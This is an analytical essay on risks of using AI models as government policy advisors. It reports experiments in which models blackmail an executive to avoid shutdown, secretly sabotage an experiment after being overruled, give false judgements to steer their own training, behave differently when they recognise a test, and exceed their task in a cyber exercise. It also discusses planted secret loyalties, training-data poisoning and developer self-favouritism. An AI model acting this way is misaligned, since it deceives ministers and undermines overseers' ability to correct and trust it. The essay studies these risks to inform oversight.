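None of these experiments shows whether models tailor their advice more than officials do. To find out, researchers could give civil servants and models the same evidence, and randomly vary the party and stated view of the minister who asks. Participants would assess the evidence and recommend a policy in separate answers, and some questions would need known answers so that researchers could tell a justified change from flattery. The civil servants would have to believe they were advising a real minister,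 because they would have little reason to flatter an imaginary one. Jensen and colleagues suggest a similar comparison, in which foreign-policy professionals could respond to the same scenarios they gave the models.

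## Could an AI advisor pursue aims of its own?

A model can tell each minister what she hopes to hear without having any agenda. A misaligned advisor would have one, and would push policy in the same direction whoever was asking. The argument that this could happen has four steps:

1. Developers train models on what evaluators approve of.
2. The results of a policy take years to appear and are hard to judge even then, so evaluators can't score advice by its results.
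3. Training can therefore reward advice that looks good over advice that is good.
4. A capable model might also acquire aims of its own, and serve them through the advice it gives.

The first step mostly describes how developers work. They also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, but welfare policy is not one of them. The second step is hard to dispute. If the minister renews her fraud software, the effect on overpayments may take three years to show, and nobody will see what the caseworkers would have achieved instead. An evaluator who has to score the briefing this afternoon can only judge whether it is clear, well sourced and convincing.

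There is good evidence for the third step in other kinds of work, and sycophancy is one example. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. A model that cheats can appear to complete a hard task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. Policy advice seems more exposed to this because its tests are looser, but direct evidence is lacking.

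None of this requires a model to have aims about policy. The model might only have learned to write briefings that evaluators like, or it might have poor judgement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saw Claude Mythos 5 prioritise information poorly on an open-ended research task. The fourth step is a much stronger claim, and most of the recent experiments are relevant to it.

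### Tests in simulated companies

In June 2025 Anthropic gave Claude control of the email account of a fictional company. Graves recounts that the model found messages showing that an executive named Kyle planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers, and VentureBeat reports blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for the leading ones. But the researchers built the scenarios to leave the models few other options, as Fortune (2025) notes, so a ministry can't use the rates to estimate how often its own advisor would misbehave.

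Newer models resorted to blackmail much less often. According to Graves, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was "near zero". Anthropic's latest explanation is that Claude learned the original behaviour from stories about machines that resist being switched off. Training on the reasons for good behaviour worked far better than training on examples of it, which had little effect. This is progress, but the blackmail test was famous by then, and a model could learn to avoid blackmail without losing the underlying tendency.

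In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures. In one simulation, an AI company overruled a model's objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and did so secretly in 11. In one of those 11 runs, it reported a routine success and admitted what it had done only when a colleague asked direct questions. Many of the other 11 models interfered openly, but only one did so secretly, and only once.

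These rates can't be used to rank the models either, because the researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures and tailored some to particular models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, used a more conventional test of whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case.

### When the use of an answer changes the answer

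Another experiment by Lynch and colleagues is much closer to policy advice. They showed models 18 transcripts in which an AI refused an instruction, such as to maintain a system for surveilling citizens, and asked whether the AI had followed its operator's instructions, to which the correct answer was always no.

The researchers then varied what they told the judging model about how its answer would be used. When a "no" would help train future models out of such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview wrongly answered "yes" 85.6% of the time. When a "yes" would have that effect, it did so only 16.7% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts were the same throughout, so misreading them can't explain the change. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they were changing the answer because of its consequences.

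Models from other developers gave the wrong answer in 1.1% to 14.4% of cases when a "no" would discourage refusals. The researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so this doesn't show that the other models are more honest than Claude models.

A model with this tendency might misreport a trial's results to a minister to prevent what she would otherwise do with them. Suppose she asks whether the fraud software worked, and mentions that a yes will lead to wider surveillance of claimants. If the model falsely said no to prevent this, many people would sympathise with its aim, but the minister would be misinformed about whether the software worked.

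When the researchers defined the two answers strictly, Mythos Preview's wrong answers fell to 6.7%. In 75.6% of cases it gave no usable answer, mostly because it refused to choose. A refusal is better than a wrong answer because an official can see it. In a separate test with the original wording, the researchers offered an explicit option to decline. Most Claude models used it most of the time, but several still gave wrong answers, and the worst did so 26.7% of the time. Officials can't define every question this strictly, though, because some, such as "Which findings matter most?", have no correct answer to check against.

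The models in this experiment were told how their answers would affect training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a Chinese model that sometimes thought about this without any prompting. The two researchers, from the safety lab Apollo Research, noticed in transcripts of ordinary tests that GLM-5.3 reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. The researchers' best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during training.

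A misaligned model could use the same reasoning to decide to behave well during training, so that training would not change its aims. Højmark and Newman therefore found one thing such a model would need, the ability to reason this way, but they did not find a model with bad aims.

### Does the model know that it is being tested?

A government would naturally test an advisor before relying on it. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that make models easy to oversee were weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). That figure does not show how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated, or whether it behaved differently as a result.

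*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5 was 32%. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

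Passing a test is weak evidence that an advisor is sound if a misaligned advisor can often recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 10% chance that its advisor is misaligned, and that a sound advisor would pass its test 95% of the time and a misaligned one 20% of the time. If the advisor passes, the ministry should lower its estimate to about 2%. But if a misaligned advisor recognises the test nine times in ten and then behaves like a sound one, it will pass 87.5% of the time, and a pass should lower the estimate only to about 9%.

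Something like this has already happened to professional testers. Apollo Research found early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 so aware of being tested that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI also disagree about whether some newer models behave better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they are aware of being evaluated.

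During a cybersecurity exercise run by UK AISI, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think that nothing is real.

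Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the year's incidents partly to "motivated reasoning" and partly to the models' willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. An advisor could have either fault without a grand hidden aim, and one that reasons its way to a convenient conclusion could still badly mislead a minister.

### Reading internal activity

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers often read it for signs of trouble, but it can be incomplete. UK AISI found that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. The institute also found that Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than an earlier model to give outputs that were misleading when compared with its own reasoning, but that Opus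 4.7 did not appear to do this.

Anthropic has developed a tool that translates some of the numerical patterns inside a model into ordinary language. According to Graves, its translations suggested that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview sometimes thought they were being tested without saying so in their written answers. Graves also describes a case in which Mythos Preview cheated on a training task and the translations suggested that it was considering how to avoid detection. Someone who checked only the answer might have missed this.

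The translations are partial and may be wrong, so they are better for deciding what to investigate than for proving a motive. Most ministries also can't use such tools without the provider's help or an open-weight model, because they rent access to a model and never see its internal numbers. Graves argues that the possibility of inspection still creates a duty to inspect. An intelligence agency can't look inside a human officer's mind, but if it can partly inspect a model and chooses not to, it will struggle to defend that choice after a failure.

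### Why advice is a hard case

Developers can forbid blackmail and train monitors to look for it, but they can't forbid an advisor from selecting and ordering facts, because that is its job. The two accurate summaries of the fraud software trial could lead a minister to opposite decisions, though neither broke any rule. UK AISI considers monitoring most useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But moving one audit from the first paragraph to the fifth takes little reasoning and looks like ordinary editing.

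A slight bias is also hard to detect within a single department. Suppose an advisor that favours automation raises the chance of a pro-automation decision from 50% to 60% whenever the choice is close. A department with 20 such choices a year would make about 12 pro-automation decisions on average instead of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across 200 choices in ten departments, the expected total would be 120 instead of 100, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. But to detect it, the departments would have to pool their records and know how the decisions would have gone with an unbiased advisor.

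A model could pursue a policy aim for years even though most of its conversations start afresh. If training gave all its copies the same preference, each could act on it separately, and the effects would add up without the copies having to coordinate.

### Has it happened?

No deployed model is publicly known to have skewed policy advice for its own ends. In the experiments, models acted against instructions in artificial settings, usually to protect some value, avoid replacement or finish a task. None of the experiments showed a model with a lasting aim for government policy. Sycophancy, poor judgement or bias from training data would usually be a better first explanation for a skewed briefing than aims of the model's own.

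Developers also rate the danger as fairly small. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". It had previously rated the risk "very low", but the summer's incidents had made it less certain. The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). These ratings offer some reassurance, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a limit to its argument, which is that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company thinks. A steady bias in welfare briefings could also do real damage without being catastrophic.

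The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence of safety, since few people have been in a position to find one. A single bad briefing would be little evidence that an advisor was pursuing its own aims. Stronger evidence would be advice slanted toward the model's apparent aim across unrelated subjects, if the slant couldn't be traced to the user's views or a planted loyalty.

Researchers could look for this by adapting the experiment with the 18 transcripts. They could ask a model for 400 briefings on the same evidence about the fraud software, and tell it in half the cases that a critical briefing would lead the department to stop using AI models, including this one. If it left out the wrongful stoppages in 30% of the ordinary briefings and 45% of those with the warning, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The case would be stronger if replacement also appeared in the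 internal readings. Finding no difference would be less informative, because a model that recognised the experiment might behave well during it.

### Treating the model as an insider

Graves proposes borrowing from counterintelligence, the work of finding spies and disloyal insiders. She draws a comparison with Kim Philby, who spied for the Soviet Union while running the anti-Soviet section of Britain's MI6. Besides stealing secrets, he could see what his colleagues suspected and which sources they trusted. An AI model in an analyst's workflow could have a similar influence over what the agency believes, without any human motive.

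She suggests that each agency should have a technically skilled counterintelligence officer who works independently of the AI provider. The officer would track which data each AI agent had read and which reports it had helped to write. The officer would also check whether agents behaved differently on high-stakes work, and whether their answers matched any available readings of their internal workings. Agencies would vet models again periodically, as they do human staff, because the models change and developers discover new failures. If an agent proved unreliable, the agency would identify the reports the agent had shaped and reopen the judgements that relied on them.

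Reopening judgements is probably the most valuable part, because it helps no matter what caused the failure. A provider can fix its model, as Graves points out, but can't withdraw an intelligence estimate. In 2002, for example, reopening judgements might have kept a known fabricator's claims about Iraq from being used again.

Repeated vetting is less dependable. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed his polygraph tests, and a model that recognises an evaluation could likewise pass it while hiding its aims. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checks on a finished model also miss problems that arise earlier in its development. Even an agency with careful officers would therefore need information from people with access inside the company developing the model.

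Anthropic has shown that AI transcripts can be reviewed after the fact on a huge scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real computer systems. The scan found three incidents but missed a fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no other incidents as serious. That search could start from obvious signs such as web addresses, but a briefing that leaves out an important audit contains no such sign. Reviewers would have to compare the briefing with everything the agent had read. Access logs would make this possible, but an analyst who knew the subject would still have to decide whether the audit belonged in the briefing.

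## Could someone else steer the advice?

A briefing can serve somebody's hidden aim even if the model that drafted it has none. The developer decides how the model behaves, an insider or a foreign service might tamper with it, a government can put pressure on the company, and anybody can publish text for the model to find. These would leave different traces, so a ministry that tests for only one could easily miss the others.

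### What the developer decides openly

A developer can shape political advice through ordinary design choices, such as how it trains the model, what standing instructions it writes, and which search tools and publishers the model relies on by default. In a ministry, the result would look like a house style, with briefings on many subjects citing the same few newspapers and institutes or treating the same position as the moderate one. Officials could look for the cause in any instructions the developer publishes, and test whether those instructions affect the advice by asking the same question under different ones.

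The best-known case involves Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. The programmer Willison (*Grok*, 2025) asked it to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok 4 searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (MacRumors, 2025) reports that in another user's test, 54 of the 64 citations referred to Musk's views.

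The instructions that Willison got Grok to reveal didn't mention Musk, and they called for sources representing all sides. He guessed that Grok had inferred that Musk's opinion counted because xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. On 15 July xAI gave nearly the same explanation, saying that when a user asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what Musk or the company had said so that it could align itself with them. xAI told the model to stop relying on those views. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025), xAI had also written in the instructions that relying on them was not the policy it wanted and that it was working on a fix to the model itself.

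This explanation is plausible because it fits what another user found: asking "who should one support" instead of "who do you support" could produce a very different answer. When Willison tried it, he got a long comparison of both sides' arguments. But xAI had an interest in calling the behaviour an accident, and outsiders couldn't inspect the training. The cause would also matter less to a minister than the effect, because advice that follows the owner's opinions is captured whether or not anyone planned it.

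People caught the problem quickly because Grok displayed its searches for its owner's opinions. If a model had learned those opinions during training, it could have repeated them without searching, and the bias would have been harder to notice.

### Models that favour their own developer

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour the companies that made them. In one test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

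Another of their tests is closer to what an official might ask for. The user had been offered a better-paid but less interesting job, and asked only for a list of relevant research papers with two-sentence summaries. One paper argues that employees can reshape their jobs to make them more meaningful, which is a reason to accept the offer. Claude Fable 5 listed it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as somewhat more favourable to moving when Anthropic was hiring. A minister who received a reading list skewed in this way would find no false statements in it.

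Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its answers when Anthropic had made the offer. The other models almost never mentioned one.

Betley and colleagues warn against using these results to rank developers. They designed most of the tests by trying them on Claude models first, which made those models' faults more likely to show up, and many of the biases were small. OpenAI's models were also sometimes biased. In a grading task, the researchers labelled answers from a single model as the work of several. Anthropic's coding agent preferred answers labelled as Claude's to those labelled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's agent did the opposite on one of two sets of questions. Both became unbiased when told to load only the questions and answers, without the labels. A ministry comparing bids from AI companies could remove the bidders' names before asking a model to score the bids.

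*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found that this kind of favouritism can depend on what a model has been told about itself. The researchers asked models to match each word in a list of good and bad words with one of two model names. On its public website, GPT-4o matched its own name with the good words and its rival's with the bad ones at least 90% of the time. Through OpenAI's programming interface, where nothing told it which model it was, its choices were close to even. The preference returned when the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT, and reversed when they said it was Gemini or Claude.

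The result is consistent with Willison's guess about Grok, though matching words is very different from advising a minister, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A department that writes its own standing instructions could easily test for this by asking about AI regulation or procurement with and without a line in those instructions naming the developer, and seeing whether the advice changes.

### A planted loyalty

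A secret loyalty is harder to find because someone has hidden it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, describes the leaders of AI companies as the most likely to plant one, and also names government officials and foreign adversaries. A company leader could use their authority over training, while a foreign intelligence service would need to recruit an employee or gain access to the company's systems. Researchers have already built small examples that outside testing missed, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*.

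A planted loyalty might affect only the few briefings that matter to its beneficiary, as in the earlier example of the missing audits, so random testing is a poor way to catch it. If the loyalty affected one question in 1,000, a test of 500 random questions would have only a 39% chance of including an affected one, and the tester would still have to recognise the skewed answer.

But the loyalty has to benefit somebody, and the same paper argues that this gives defenders something specific to look for. Testers could list the parties with the means and a motive, such as the developer, its owners, the governing party and a few foreign states. They could then write questions whose answers could greatly benefit each party, and check whether the answers change when they swap the names. This would still miss a beneficiary they hadn't thought of, or a model that detected the test. People might then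 discover the loyalty only through a whistleblower, the company's training records, or a later review of many briefings.

### When the buyer is also the judge

AI companies may build models that favour the government without any tampering or orders from officials. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes the US executive branch's power over these companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department controls export licences for the chips they depend on, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce antitrust law. The companies therefore have good reason to anticipate what the administration wants, much as intelligence analysts did before the Iraq war.

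The institutions best placed to catch this, including the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, also belong to the executive branch. The Foundation for American Innovation expects them to look hard for loyalties to a company or a foreign state, but thinks they have no incentive to look for loyalty to the executive itself. It adds that the access officials need to check a model could also let them influence how it behaves.

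It cites as a precedent the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts during the pandemic. Two lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, and didn't decide whether the pressure was lawful. The episode is evidence that governments are tempted to pressure companies that control information, but not that any administration has made a model favour it.

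In a briefing, this kind of capture would look like independent support for what the government already wanted. The capture could be worse for an ally that rents the same model. A European trade ministry, for example, might get advice on American tariffs that reflected Washington's preferences. Testers might detect the pressure by comparing the government version with the public one, or a model's answers before and after a change of president. Former employees might also reveal it.

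The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to set up its own evaluator, either in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency that answers to Congress, or in a new body. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models that government uses, including the commercial products common in congressional offices, and would report to Congress and publish its results where possible. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* also recommends that the GAO be able to audit AI in national security. It notes that companies are badly placed to do this because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. It argues that reform is feasible, partly because Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year and partly because Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon has drawn its attention to the subject.

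Such an evaluator would be most useful for judging neutrality. An executive order already requires government AI to be truthful and ideologically neutral, which Forethought considers a good rule. But if only the executive decides what counts as neutral, a model could pass by agreeing with the executive. Congress would often judge differently, though perhaps not when the president's party controls it. Its members also have political preferences. The evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing its questions after each round of tests, so that outsiders could repeat the tests and dispute the scoring.

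### Text left for models to find

People with no access to a model or its developer can still publish text that the model might pick up in training or when it searches the web. This happened by accident in another case involving Grok. xAI explained that Grok had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who deliberately put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users get around the model's safety rules. The researcher acted alone and for reasons unrelated to policy. Banerjee and Aarne argue that a state could do much more damage with a coordinated campaign.

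A foreign propaganda service could publish the text, but so could a lobby group or the firm that sells the minister's fraud software. They would need little more than some websites and a model to write for them. They would have the most influence on obscure subjects. Suppose the firm puts up 30 pages praising its software. Those pages would make up only 6% of what a search could return if 500 genuine pages discuss the subject, but 60% if there are only 20.

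The briefing would then contain a claim that several sources appear to confirm. Unlike a planted loyalty, this kind of steering often leaves evidence that an official can check. She can open the citations and see whether the pages are new, share the same wording or give no original source. A department could also limit searches to material it trusts, such as legislation and official audits, but this wouldn't remove anything the model had already learned in training.

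Banerjee and Aarne consider a broad ideological slant the least worrying form of tampering, because standard tests can find it fairly easily. Those tests are less likely to catch bias on a narrow subject, since a general test of political bias is unlikely to include a question about one contractor's fraud software.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside testers can usually only ask a model questions. In an experiment described by the Foundation for American Innovation, auditors who also had the model's parameters and training data found a hidden goal, while a team that could only ask questions did not. This is a good reason for AI companies to let in independent assessors, as Anthropic and OpenAI both began to do in late 2026.

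Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But it can't veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). This is a real improvement. METR's assessment of the company's August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the report itself, and Anthropic could have blocked the review, though it didn't.

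Redactions can still make it hard for readers to check an evaluator's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the removal, so readers know that much of the evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what it showed.

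OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. In November the company announced pilots with four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit lab Transluce, describes a six-week project with access that is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

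Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and couldn't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She added that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

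None of the assessment scopes quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions planted loyalties. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. This might catch a loyalty planted by a spy, but a model secretly loyal to the company's own chief executive might not count as working against the developer. A government that buys these models could ask for future assessments to cover who can change the training and whether anyone could do so without leaving a record.

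### The defenders' advantages

Someone who wants to plant a loyalty also has to keep it secret. Many people work on a frontier model, and several might notice an unexplained change to its training. Suppose 20 employees would have to know about the plan, and each has a 5% chance of revealing it in a given year. If they decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will talk within a year. With three employees, the chance is 14%.

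This advantage may shrink as AI does more of the work. Forethought describes a chief executive who has replaced employees with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal, without any other person knowing. This would require AI much more capable than the models of 2025, when Forethought published the scenario. But NPR reported that METR's assessment showed Anthropic was already using AI to speed up model development significantly. Companies could compensate by requiring several people to approve any change to a model's training and by keeping logs that even senior executives can't alter.

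Companies can also monitor their training data by filtering out suspicious material and recording where the rest came from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this along with tighter security, audits of the finished model and monitoring during use, but they consider all four defences badly underdeveloped. The DeepSeek case shows that at least one developer's checks were too weak to stop one determined person.

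A company that sells to thousands of businesses and governments would lose most of these customers if it were caught secretly rigging its model. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks companies might even welcome independent tests, because they could truthfully tell an official who asked for a hidden favour that the testers would find it. A foreign intelligence service would be harder to deter, because the company would bear most of the commercial damage.

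Members of the public also help to monitor the models they use. Users discovered Grok's searches for Musk's opinions within days of its release, and xAI responded within a week. A version built for an intelligence agency would have far fewer users, and secrecy rules could stop them from telling anyone outside what they noticed.

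## What happens when a few companies supply most of the advice?

A skewed or tampered-with model does more damage when more of the government relies on it. American and British officials get most of their AI models from a handful of American companies. Those companies can also cut off access, by choice or because the US government orders them to. In 2026 the US government twice restricted who could use Anthropic's models, and both times officials who had done nothing wrong lost access.

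### How few suppliers there are

In 2025 the Pentagon awarded AI agreements worth up to $200 million each to four companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That August the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, announced deals under its OneGov programme. OpenAI offered ChatGPT at $1 per agency for a year, Anthropic offered Claude for $1, and Google offered Gemini at $0.47 per agency.

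At these prices, an agency can adopt a model without weighing its cost against analysts' salaries. The companies may still profit from the deals, because they can charge more later if agencies find it hard to leave.

Different AI tools available to British departments can run on the same model, so departments may have less choice than they seem to. Redbox, for example, relied on models from the same few American companies. An official who switches tools may still get advice from the same model.

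A few American companies also dominate cloud computing, through which departments often buy AI. The Next Web (2026) reports that 95% of central and local public bodies in the UK spent money with the largest cloud providers in 2023/24. Of £17.7 billion spent with major technology suppliers, £9.9 billion went to those providers or their resellers. These figures cover far more than AI, but they show which companies already have contracts that a department could extend. Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained in *Rewiring the state* (2026) that the government seemed "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large suppliers.

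### Lost access, shared errors and weak bargaining

The most obvious danger is losing access. A provider might go bankrupt, retire a model, change its terms or obey a government order. If this happened on a Wednesday, the official preparing Friday's briefing on the fraud software would need another way to write it. The briefing might only be late if her department could still do its own analysis, but otherwise it might not get written at all.

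Shared errors can do harm even if the service never stops. If the welfare department uses a model to draft its case for the software, and the finance ministry uses the same model to check that case, the model may overlook the same audit both times. Departments are supposed to catch each other's mistakes, as the US Energy Department tried to do with the CIA's claims about aluminium tubes. Using different companies' models would help, but probably less than officials expect, because those models make some of the same mistakes.

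Dependence also weakens a government's bargaining position. A provider that knows a department can't leave may raise its prices, refuse an audit or resist regulation. News Sniffer's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* quotes one critic of the Humphrey tools who argued that the government can't regulate AI companies effectively while building them into its own work. But a government also has power over its suppliers, since it can ban a product or withhold a licence. Which side has more bargaining power depends largely on which could more easily do without the other.

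### What it costs to switch

A department that changes its model has to redo a lot of work. Its standing instructions may produce different results with the new model, so staff must rewrite and test them. Engineers must reconnect the software that feeds documents to the model and files its answers. Officials who have learned where the old model tends to make mistakes must learn this again for the new one. If the department has measured the old model's political lean, it must also repeat that measurement.

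Security approval can take the longest. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In an emergency, a defence ministry can therefore choose only among companies it has already approved, even if others sell good models.

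Switching costs let a supplier charge more. Suppose a rival offers an equally good model for £1 million a year, but moving to it would cost £1.5 million in staff time and testing. Over a three-year contract, the current supplier can charge up to £1.5 million a year before switching becomes cheaper. The department would then pay 50% more for the same service, and a company that expects this can afford to offer the first year free.

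### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

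On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as an essential supplier.

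Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave heavier users such as the Pentagon six months. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

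The order also showed how quickly agencies could stop using Claude. The government's personnel office blocked it the same day, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. The health department told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it didn't yet know what relied on Claude. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for removal. Contractors who had built Claude into their products had a harder time, and their trade associations described "workflows thrown into disarray". Agencies seem able to replace a chatbot that officials use directly within days, but replacing a model built into other software can take months.

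Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The courts disagreed at every stage.

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The orders of 27 February and a designation under a defence procurement law | A designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Early ruling | Suspended the measures (26 March) | Refused to suspend the designation (8 April) |
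| Main ruling | Mostly for Anthropic (27 August) | For the Pentagon, 2–1 (25 September) |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had no good reason to think that the company would sabotage its own model. The appeals court majority in Washington held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to do so.

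For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Under the August judgment, it can't punish contractors for unrelated business with Anthropic, and departments such as the Treasury can't enforce the president's order, though they can still choose another supplier for ordinary reasons. The technology trade association CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

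### Who had power over whom

Anthropic had limited control over the Pentagon's Claude, and its restrictions existed only in the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company couldn't see the Pentagon's questions, and couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but later dropped this argument and said the company might tamper with a future version instead. Any provider could do that, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other "black box" models.

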